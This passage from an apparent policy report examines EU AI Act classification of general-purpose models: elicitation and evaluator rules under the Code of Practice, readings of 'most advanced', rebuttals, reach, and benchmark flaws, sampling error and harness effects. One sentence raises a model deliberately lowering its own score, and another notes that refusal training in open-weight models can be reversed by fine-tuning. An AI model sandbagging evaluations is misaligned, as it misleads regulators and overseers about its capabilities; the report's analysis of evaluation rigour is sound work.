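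An assessor would also ask whether the provider of an open-weight model tested a fine-tuned version, because people who want to misuse such a model can often reverse its refusal training.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared this part of the Code with what eight developers had reported about elicitation. It found relevant information for only three.

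- **Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5)** reported using tools, extra computing time and prompts improved after failures. Its tests on chemical and biological risks included versions of the model trained to be helpful without refusing.
- **OpenAI (GPT-5)** reported up to 12 attempts at some cyber tasks. It also used custom training, prompting and supporting software, but did not specify which evaluations used which technique.
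- **Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro)** reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests. In tests of machine-learning research it listed 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours, which both come to about 32 hours of work.

The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all read "Not Mentioned", meaning that the institute found no account of elicitation, though the companies may still have done it. All eight models are at least a year old, so the comparison doesn't show what providers do in late 2026. It does show why an assessor needs the provider's internal records. Even OpenAI's fairly full account would not have let an outsider work out how hard the company had tried to elicit capabilities relevant to a particular risk.

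Full elicitation makes scores harder to compare across providers, which is a problem for classification under Article 51 but not under Article 55. If every provider gets the best result it can, a company with a skilled evaluation team will report higher scores than a weaker team would get from the same model, so the ranking partly reflects the teams' skill. For Article 51, providers could first run a common set-up that is generous enough not to severely limit any model, then report their best results separately. The common set-up would allow a fair comparison, and a large gap between the two results would be a sign to the AI Office that the set-up was understating the model's capabilities.

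### Staff, access and time

The Code expects evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. They can show this with a doctorate, recognised publications, three years of relevant work, or a widely used evaluation they designed. An assessor would check who did the work and what they had done before, and would have reason to doubt a biological test run only by machine-learning engineers.

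The team also needs adequate access to the model. Depending on the test, this can include:

- the model's written reasoning before it answers;
- its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text;
- the raw scores from which it chooses each next token;
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

The last of these matters most for measuring capability, because a model can refuse questions it is able to answer. An assessor would want a record of which versions the team tested and any access the provider denied.

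The evaluation team also needs enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the result. An engineer reading the transcripts would probably have caught the fault with DeepSeek-R1 by noticing answers that stopped halfway. A log of the faults the team found and fixed is useful evidence, but an empty log for a complex agent test may only mean that nobody looked for faults.

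The guideline of 20 business days covers designing or adapting a test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. A provider that tested for the Code's four specified risks one after another, at 20 days each, would need 80 business days, or about 16 weeks. With separate teams working in parallel, it could finish in four weeks but would need more specialists. An assessor would compare the test dates with the release date, since a provider that gets results a day before launch has no time to act on them.

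### Independent external evaluators

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, has criticised a standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Code therefore requires evaluations by qualified outsiders in addition to the provider's own. These evaluators must know the risk area, have experience of model evaluations, protect information properly and agree to keep commercial secrets. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

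One of the two exceptions is for models that are about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. A new flagship will rarely qualify, because it usually beats its predecessors on some relevant benchmark. The exception should mainly help smaller models and minor updates.

The other exception applies if a provider looks early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse, since a provider could offer too little money, access or time and then report that it found nobody. An assessor should ask for the date of the call, the terms of the offer and the reasons for rejecting each applicant.

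If outside evaluators took part, the Model Report must explain why they were chosen and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

The Code also requires providers to give free access to an adequate number of independent evaluators after release, again with an exception for similarly safe or safer models. A provider may not retaliate against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators can find mistakes that the first ones missed, though people will already be using the model.

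### How the AI Office assesses evaluators

"Independent" needs a more exact definition if evaluators are to check a company that selects and may pay them. The Code rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. A strict reading could exclude any firm that accepts a fee, while a loose one could admit a firm that gets most of its income from one developer.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which would allow degrees between these extremes. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the Office selected 20 organisations for their experience of evaluating these models and the quality of their work on AI governance, and that experts from 19 took part.

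The participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, where the Code's definition is hardest to apply. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in a written report of 21 October 2026. It describes these replies as its current views, which may change as the field develops, so a provider cannot yet treat a good score as permanent approval.

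The system also has a limited scope. The July workshop concerned evaluators that providers engage under the Code. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that the workshop did not concern the scientific panel or the experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92. If a provider used an outside evaluator's results to contest its classification, the AI Office would have good reason to consider the same qualities, but nothing so far commits it to using the same scores.

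### Embedded evaluation

An outside evaluator normally tests what the provider supplies, for as long as the provider allows. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 concerns embedded evaluations, in which qualified independent evaluators get employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office will hold an online workshop on the subject in January 2027.

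Embedded evaluators could check claims that are almost impossible to check from outside. For example, they could see whether a company ran a test five times and reported the most convenient result, or whether staff had doubts that were left out of the final report. With access to models before release, they could also find a dangerous ability while there was still time to change the launch.

However, working inside a company for months makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. They may come to share the staff's assumptions or hope for a job there. The AI Office therefore asks whether companies should rotate individual evaluators and whether evaluators should observe cooling-off periods. It also asks for proposals on which internal records evaluators should see, how to settle disputes about the scope of their work, and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact their findings.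 One suggestion is that reports indicate where a provider removed material and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

Embedded evaluation seems better suited to Article 55 than to Article 51. It can give detailed evidence about one company's models and safety practices, but classification under Article 51 depends on comparing models from different companies, which would be difficult for evaluators with different access at each one.

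### Evidence from after release

The Signatory Taskforce, where companies that signed the Code discuss its implementation with the AI Office, has considered how to make tests more realistic. At its third meeting, it discussed scenarios for harmful manipulation through chatbots, other applications or widely distributed AI-generated content. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that these scenarios are meant to guide testing. The group also discussed combining companies' forecasts of when models might reach more dangerous capability levels, which could help providers prepare tests in time.

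CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on the use of a released model can complement pre-release evaluations. Usage data are a direct check on the external validity of those evaluations. If a provider tested its model as a chatbot but the data show that half its customers run it as an agent with access to their files, the provider tested the wrong set-up. The Code requires providers to update the Model Report if new developments materially undermine the external validity of the evaluations.

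### Thresholds, circularity and cost

People can trust a result because the procedure was sound and still disagree about what it means. The Code requires each provider to define its own measurable levels of risk, based on model capabilities, and to leave a safety margin. Two companies could therefore run the same test equally well, get the same score and reach opposite conclusions.

Some companies' safety frameworks also have "marginal-risk" clauses that let a provider change its approach if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe model. The AI Office told the taskforce that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. This guidance limits when a provider should change its own threshold, but it does not set a common threshold for all providers.

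Article 51 lets the regulator compare models instead of setting a fixed capability level, and good procedure ensures that no model has an unfair advantage. But procedure cannot determine which model to use as the reference or how close another model must come to it, so this view only partly explains what makes a method "appropriate".

The charge of circularity is partly right. The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best methods, so a handful of companies could keep that standard low by agreeing to do little. The Code's "state of the art" is a more demanding standard, defined as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Academic and government researchers can therefore raise this second standard without the companies' consent. Providers must also keep a justification for the method they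 choose and show it to the AI Office on request.

Public institutes have begun to write down what good evaluation involves. UK AISI describes guidance on how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and improve elicitation step by step. It also reports recommendations that evaluators describe each evaluation and its elicitation separately and include estimates of uncertainty. Assessors can use this work as an outside reference, but it isn't binding. They will also still depend on companies to some extent, because companies will often be the first to know which techniques get the most from their own models.

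Small providers may struggle with the cost. Small and medium-sized companies can shorten their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations, but the Code does not exempt them from scientific rigour. It encourages companies to share methods and infrastructure, and they need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) argues for evaluations and documents that regulators in several countries can use, so companies do not pay for the same work more than once.

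These measures help companies already in the upper tier, most of which have paid for very large training runs. They would do less for a small company with a model just under the compute threshold if Article 51 required everyone to follow the full procedure. Such a company could instead run a few inexpensive tests under published conditions, keep the transcripts, and follow the full procedure only if its result is close to the reference model's or the company and the AI Office disagree about it.

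## Which models count as "most advanced", and whether that is enough

The Act sets "the most advanced" general-purpose models as the standard for comparison but does not identify them, so how high a model must score depends on which models it is compared with. Lawyers also disagree about whether matching those models is enough to place a model in the upper tier, or whether it must also present systemic risk. If it must, a capability test is not enough, and the evidence must also cover possible harm.

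### One model, a group or a date

On the narrowest reading of "most advanced", only a model that equals or beats the single best one would qualify. Article 3 counts against this reading because it refers to "models" in the plural. The reading would also have the strange result that a company could drop out of the upper tier, with its duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting, on the day a rival overtook it.

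Another reading fixes the comparison at the frontier of August 2024, when the Act entered into force, but the Act and the Commission's guidance point towards a moving frontier. Recital 111 does tie the 10^25 threshold to the state of the art at that time, and a fixed frontier would give companies certainty. But under the same recital the threshold should be adjusted over time, and Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep it in line with the state of the art. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says that the required level is not fixed and that it expects the level to rise with capabilities. A Commission Q&A likewise links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time".

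The remaining reading, a leading group whose membership changes, fits the text best. Under the guidelines, the test is whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models at the time of notification". The guidelines don't specify the group's size or lower limit, and their definition is circular. They treat having high-impact capabilities as the same thing as being among the most advanced models, so a model belongs to the group if it matches the group. Someone therefore has to choose the first members another way. The reference model in the Joint Research Centre's (JRC) proposal for a general capability score would provide a starting point, but the proposal leaves the choice of that model to the regulator.

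### The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 providers

In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice, the independent experts who led the chapter's drafting explain that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk obligations. They give OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models they meant.

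Their main reason is the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They accept that 10^25 FLOP may have been a suitable threshold when only a handful of models exceeded it. But they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed it within a few years, which is too many to plausibly count as the "most advanced".

The chairs ask the Commission to update the threshold and to set up a fast, reliable way for providers to contest the presumption. They also want it to explore thresholds based on capability, and to publish enforcement priorities that limit the obligations to risks specific to frontier models. They support expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, even for this small group.

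The figure refers to companies, and one company can have several leading models, so it is compatible with the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted the regulator to focus on. The figure is also better evidence about the Code than about the Act. The chairs designed demanding duties, such as external evaluation and at least four weeks for most tests, for companies that could afford them. They did not write Article 3, so their assumption cannot limit whom it covers.

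### The case for covering more models

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that models can cause large-scale harm without being at the frontier. They cite image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make sexualised fakes of real women and girls, and repeated failures of older AI in banks. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model loses its systemic-risk status because newer models have overtaken it, even though its risks and uses have not changed.

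They contrast this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An old platform that still has that many users keeps those duties, however advanced its newer competitors are.

Much of their argument turns on the word "specific" in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three possible meanings:

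- **A kind of risk that only the most advanced models pose.** This would exclude most risks, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- **A level of risk that is significantly higher in the most advanced models.** Help with biological weapons would qualify if leading models gave attackers much more of it than older ones did.
- **A risk from any capability that the most advanced models have, even if other models share it.** Ordinary text generation would count, so large-scale discrimination and false information could qualify.

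They would prefer the broadest meaning but conclude that current law supports the one based on level. That meaning fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability and severity of harm, and Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capability.

For example, suppose 2% of amateur attackers succeed with the help of an ordinary model and 10% with a leading one. The difference is large, so the risk is specific to the leading model. A year later, ordinary models have improved and 9% succeed with them. The leading model now adds little, so the risk may no longer count as systemic, even though attackers with ordinary models succeed more than four times as often as before.

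Hacker and colleagues therefore make a stronger case for amending the Act than for reinterpreting it. They would define systemic risk without mentioning the frontier and state separately which models Article 55 covers, using criteria such as compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. Legislators could then exempt small companies openly, without implying that their models are harmless. Under the current text, an older or weaker model is more likely to enter the upper tier by designation.

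### Two lines on the same scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. GPT-4o, the example reference model in the JRC proposal, scores 128.8, while GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026, scores 167. A regulator could keep GPT-4o as the reference or set the threshold a fixed number of points below the current leader. The table applies both approaches to four well-known models, with two possible point gaps for the second approach.

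| Model | Index score | Fixed line at GPT-4o (128.8) | 15 points below the leader (152) | 20 points below the leader (147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | In | Out | Out |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | In | Out | Out |
| GPT-5 | 150 | In | Out | In |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | In | In | In |
| **Models caught** | | **4 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

These lines are illustrative, and so are the counts, since the index covers more than 260 models. The Act provides no basis for choosing 15 points rather than 20, but that choice determines whether GPT-5 is in the upper tier.

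The lines also represent very different levels of ability. By the index's formula, a model at 128.8 should score about 3% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, while a model at 152 should score about 80%. A regulator that used the GPT-4o line in 2026 would include models that nobody in the field would still call advanced.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because new models keep passing it and old ones never fall below it. In the JRC experts' comparison, which uses a different scale, nine of 33 models were already at or above GPT-4o's level in early 2025. A moving threshold keeps the group smaller but makes each model's status temporary. For example, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and was 17 points behind the leading model 13 months later.

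With a moving line set 15 points below the leading model, a company that pulled 20 points ahead of everyone else would be the only one left in the upper tier. Its competitors would lose their duties without having become any safer. A regulator could avoid this by measuring from the third- or fifth-best model instead.

### When the frontier moves on

Article 51 puts a model in the upper tier if it "has" high-impact capabilities. The present tense suggests that a model should leave the tier once it no longer matches the most advanced ones. But the Act gives a provider a right to request reassessment only if the Commission designated the model. A model's training compute also never falls, so the presumption in Article 51(2) remains. Hacker and colleagues assume that overtaken models lose their status. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts that the required level will change but does not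 say what happens to models already in the upper tier.

The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. A model from 2024 could fall behind, then catch up through further training in 2026. If status strictly followed capability, the model could leave the upper tier and return while legally remaining the same model.

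The problem will start to matter in practice on 2 August 2027, when the rules begin to apply to models that were on the market before August 2025. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, having trained it with almost four times the threshold amount of compute. By August 2027 it will probably be far behind the most advanced models, but the presumption will still cover it.

If Meta notifies the Commission of the model only then, the comparison "at the time of notification" should favour Meta. A company that notified the Commission of an equally capable model in 2025 would have had it compared with less advanced models, and the company has no clear right to a new comparison. Providers of equally capable models could therefore have different duties because they notified the Commission at different times.

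### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

On a plain reading of Article 51(1), high-impact capabilities are enough to place a general-purpose model in the upper tier. A model belongs there if it meets "any of the following conditions", and having such capabilities is one of them. The provision on capabilities does not require separate proof of risk.

Hacker and colleagues argue that being among the most advanced models is not enough, because the provision's purpose is to control systemic risk. On the plain reading, any such model would qualify even if it could not cause large-scale harm, for example because it had near-perfect safeguards. They conclude that a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. The risk would have to be significant, specific to those capabilities, and able to spread at scale through the value chain.

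Article 3(65) partly supports them. It treats the capabilities and the risk as different things, and it would be odd for a definition to list several elements if the first always entailed the others. But it defines a term rather than setting a condition for classification, and the legislators did not add "and presents systemic risk" to the condition in Article 51(1)(a).

Recital 111 supports the opposite reading. It states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model with high-impact capabilities should "be considered to present systemic risks". On this reading, the legislators inferred the risk from the capabilities so that nobody would have to prove it for each model. The recital is not binding, but it is the clearest statement of their reasoning.

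Both sides can use the rebuttal clause in Article 52(2), which lets a provider argue that a model with high-impact capabilities "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks. The clause confirms that a model can have such capabilities without presenting systemic risks, and that the absence of risk ultimately matters. But a provider would hardly need an exceptional procedure to remove a model from the upper tier if models without systemic risk were never in it.

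The clause makes most sense if high-impact capabilities are enough to put a model in the upper tier and the absence of systemic risk is a ground for removing it. The guidelines follow this pattern. When the European Commission accepts a provider's arguments, the model is "no longer" classified as having systemic risk, and the extra duties end only when the provider is told of the decision. The example of near-perfect safeguards also does not work, because the Commission does not count safeguards at this stage.

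It is hard to say which developers could then succeed with an argument about risk alone. One possibility is a developer that removed all dangerous biological and cyber material from a leading model's training data. The developer could call the missing knowledge a characteristic of the model, while the Commission could call the filtering a safeguard. The guidelines call for information about data curation but do not settle which description applies.

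Under the plain reading, tests only need to compare models' capabilities. Under the purposive reading, a model would also have to show dangerous capabilities in testing, so fewer models would qualify. Neither reading would let a safety benchmark alone put a weaker model in the upper tier under point (a), as one version of Vanschoren's dual-trigger framework would. Such a model could enter the upper tier only if the Commission designated it.

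### How a rebuttal works

The rebuttal procedure is the closest thing to official guidance on what counts as appropriate evidence of capability, because it requires the Commission to decide whether a particular model matches the most advanced ones.

The provider starts by submitting a notification with the estimated training compute, to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP), and a description of how it made the estimate. With the notification, it can also argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk. The guidelines give much more detail on the first argument.

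| Evidence | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Benchmark results, or forecasts of them | Providers should include what they have when they notify |
| Number of parameters and training examples, architecture, training techniques, data curation | Strongly advised, as support for the results |
| Types of input and output, expected tool use, context length (how much text the model can take in at once) | Strongly advised |
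| How far training compute exceeds the threshold | The Commission weighs it against the other evidence |
| Information that becomes available after notification | The Commission may take it into account |
| Safeguards, whether in place or planned | Not a ground for leaving the upper tier |

The Commission then decides whether to accept the arguments. If it intends to reject them, it must first give the provider a draft decision and a chance to respond. The provider may also see the file, except for other parties' confidential information. The final decision must give reasons, so published decisions, even with trade secrets removed, could gradually show which evidence persuades the Commission.

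If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, it confirms that the model has been in the upper tier since it met the capability condition. If it accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, or when the provider learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse the decision, and it can also designate the model later. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Commission adds that a decision may allow for uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for reassessment. This could let models leave the upper tier after newer ones overtake them, though that depends on the Commission including such conditions in its decisions.

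The guidelines do not require a common test set-up or an outside evaluator, so they are less demanding than the Code's safety chapter. However, the provider must still "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and a few favourable scores might not be enough to do that.

Without a reference model, neither side can know how much evidence is enough. For example, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might score 135 on the Epoch index. If GPT-4o sets the line, the model is more than six points above it, and the provider's argument fails. If the line is 15 points below the leading model of September 2026, the model is 17 points below the line, and the provider has a strong case with the same test results.

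Timing also affects early notifications, which can come months before the model is finished. If the Commission compares the finished model's forecast score with the most advanced models on the day of notification, the provider's case is harder to make than it would be with a comparison on the release date, because competitors may release better models in the meantime.

### Reach as another route

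The Commission can also designate a model because of its impact, which capability tests cannot measure. Under Annex XIII, it must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market due to its reach if it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion. Neither figure makes designation automatic, since the Commission must still assess all the criteria together.

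In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), another external study for the JRC, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues propose a way to measure reach. They define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model, excluding those who only read its output. Their main concern is bias. A slight political or cultural slant may hardly affect one user but could shift public opinion across millions, even if the model is not especially capable. They think such harm is less severe than the worst misuse of a frontier model but is almost certainly happening already.

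Companies that make a model available, including those that host other developers' models, would report three numbers each month:

- registered users of their own websites and apps;
- unique internet addresses, for services that don't require registration;
- users who reach the model through an API.

Only people who sent more than a set number of requests would count, which would exclude someone who tried the model once. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. API figures alone would be misleading, because one API customer may run an app with three million users. That customer would report its own users too, making the total 3,000,001 instead of 1, with negligible double counting.

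Röttger and colleagues reject download counts and surveys as substitutes, because downloads don't show how many people use a model and most people don't know which version they are using. They suggest that reach should matter only when a model affects millions of users, far above the threshold of 10,000 businesses in Annex XIII. They do not examine whether the Act allows the Commission to demand monthly reports.

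The legal basis for designating a model on reach alone is also uncertain. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact", and Recital 111 presents reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, and treats reach as one way such a risk can affect the market. The provider of a popular but mediocre model could use that definition to challenge the designation.

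### What would settle the disputes

To define the comparison group, the Commission would need to name a reference model or a margin, set the date of the comparison, and say when an overtaken model leaves the upper tier. A delegated act could make those choices binding. New guidelines would be quicker to write and easier to revise, but a provider could still contest them in court. The EU's Court of Justice could rule out a comparison frozen in August 2024, but it is unlikely to choose between a margin of 15 points and one of 20. The Commission could also provide an answer in practice by removing an old model from its public list of models with systemic risk only because newer ones had overtaken it.

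The Court could settle whether high-impact capabilities are enough in a single case. A suitable case would involve a provider that admits its model is among the most advanced, argues that it presents no systemic risk, and does not comply with Article 55 while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the provider is right about the risk, it never owed the Article 55 duties on the purposive reading, but on the plain reading it owed them from the day its model met the capability condition, and the Commission could fine it for any period before its argument was accepted. Legislators could make such a case unnecessary by adding systemic risk to Article 51(1)(a) as a second condition, or by stating that capability alone is enough.

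## Whether a measured score can be trusted

If the Commission named a reference model and a margin, classification would depend on comparing two scores, either of which could be wrong. Test questions can be faulty, answers can leak into training data, and a short test can favour one model by chance. The software around a model can limit its performance, and a developer, or possibly the model itself, can deliberately lower the score.

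Some of these errors raise a score and others lower it. The direction matters under Article 51 because a provider will complain about a misleadingly high score but has no reason to look for the mistake behind a low one that keeps it out of the upper tier.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is one of the six benchmarks in the Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposal for a general capability score. The model gets a description of a real software fault and the code that contains it, and it succeeds only if its repair passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

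Even so, many faulty problems remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required a particular way of writing the repair, and in 18.8% they checked for features missing from the description. For example, one set of tests relied on a function called "get_annotation". That name is not in the description, so a correct repair that used a different one would fail.

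About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass any of them by skill alone, the highest score a model could legitimately earn would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Models can solve some of these tasks from memory, because the code and its repairs are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning drew on the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, and all three could reproduce parts of the original repairs or task descriptions. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID.

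Together, these faults can produce the wrong ranking of models. An over-strict test rejects a good solution that a model worked out but accepts one it remembers. A model whose developer carefully removed the benchmark from its training data could therefore score lower than an equally capable model whose developer did not. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks count, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

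OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair can pass. The best models had reached 80.3%, so even if they solved every sound task, about ten points of that score must have come from broken ones.

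Keeping a benchmark's questions private makes leaks less likely but gives outsiders less chance to spot mistakes. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it. This arrangement would be hard to defend if a regulator used the scores to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors.

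Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models show significantly greater mathematical ability on the corrected version, although the models had not changed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post and so fairly weak evidence, adds that the ranking stayed broadly the same. If so, faulty questions affect a comparison between models less than they affect whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark. The regulator would still have to retest the reference model after each correction, as after any other change to the benchmarks.

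*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks and shows that these are not isolated cases. Its authors work at the JRC but do not speak for the Commission. In one analysis of 24 leading language-model benchmarks, only four came with the scripts needed to repeat the results. In another, the developers of only nine of 30 models reported how far their training data overlapped with the test questions.

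A benchmark with correct answers can still measure the wrong thing. Eriksson and colleagues describe a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% without the images that showed chest drains.

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily)" provide the assurances that policymakers want. They also reject citation counts as a way to choose trustworthy benchmarks, whereas the JRC proposal uses them as a rough guide. Eriksson and colleagues have the stronger case, because SWE-bench Verified was very widely accepted and its scores still could not be trusted.

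A regulator could audit each benchmark before adopting it, and AI has reduced the work this takes. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks as suspicious, and five engineers then reviewed each of those. But SWE-bench Verified was also the product of an expert review, so an audit doesn't guarantee that the remaining questions are sound.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect benchmark contains only a sample of the questions that its authors could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool and estimates how much a score would vary from draw to draw. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions:

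Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The table shows this margin for a model that answers half the questions correctly, and how the margin affects the JRC score.

| Benchmark | Questions | 95% margin | Effect on the JRC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | ±14 points | Not in the four-benchmark formula |
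| HumanEval | 164 | ±8 points | ±0.15 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | ±7 points | ±0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | ±1 point | ±0.02 |

The GPQA-diamond figure of about 0.23 is 0.07 multiplied by the benchmark's weight in the formula, 3.27. If the threshold is GPT-4o's score of 0.99, then Qwen-2.5 72B (1.11), Mistral Large (0.94) and GPT-4o-mini (0.80) are all within 0.23 of it, so luck on this one benchmark could change how any of them is classified.

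The reference model's score also has a margin of error. If two models each answer about half of GPQA-diamond correctly, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 10 percentage points between their scores, or 0.32 on the JRC scale.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, suggests two inexpensive improvements. One is to compare the models question by question rather than only by their totals. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so some of the chance variation cancels out. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the margin of error on the difference falls from about 10 points to 7.

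Running a test several times and averaging the results, as the JRC protocol does for GPQA-diamond, reduces the margin of error. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, three runs would cut the margin on one model's score from 7 points to about 5. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave a margin of 4 points, because repeating a test does not add new questions.

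Article 51 is about a model's capabilities, and the 198 questions are only a way to estimate them, so a provider would have a weak argument that the law should look only at the questions the regulator chose and not at a larger pool. Even if that argument were accepted and only the randomness in the model's answers mattered, three runs would have a margin of about 3 points. That is 0.11 on the JRC scale, about twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o.

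The usual formula for the margin of error gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets everything right, because it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, gives a more sensible range of 93% to 100% for a model that solves all 50 tasks in the short version of SWE-bench Verified.

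Related questions widen the margin of error further. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple estimate. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects, so 50 of them may provide less information than 50 independent questions would. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, which is expensive for tests where a model works as an agent. The JRC study proposed the 50-task version to save money.

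### One model under two harnesses

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and records its answers during a test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the harness can matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses.

In the Standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for the model. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories to fit its context window.

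| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the provider's memory features and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without those features. The best result with the provider's harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

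OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

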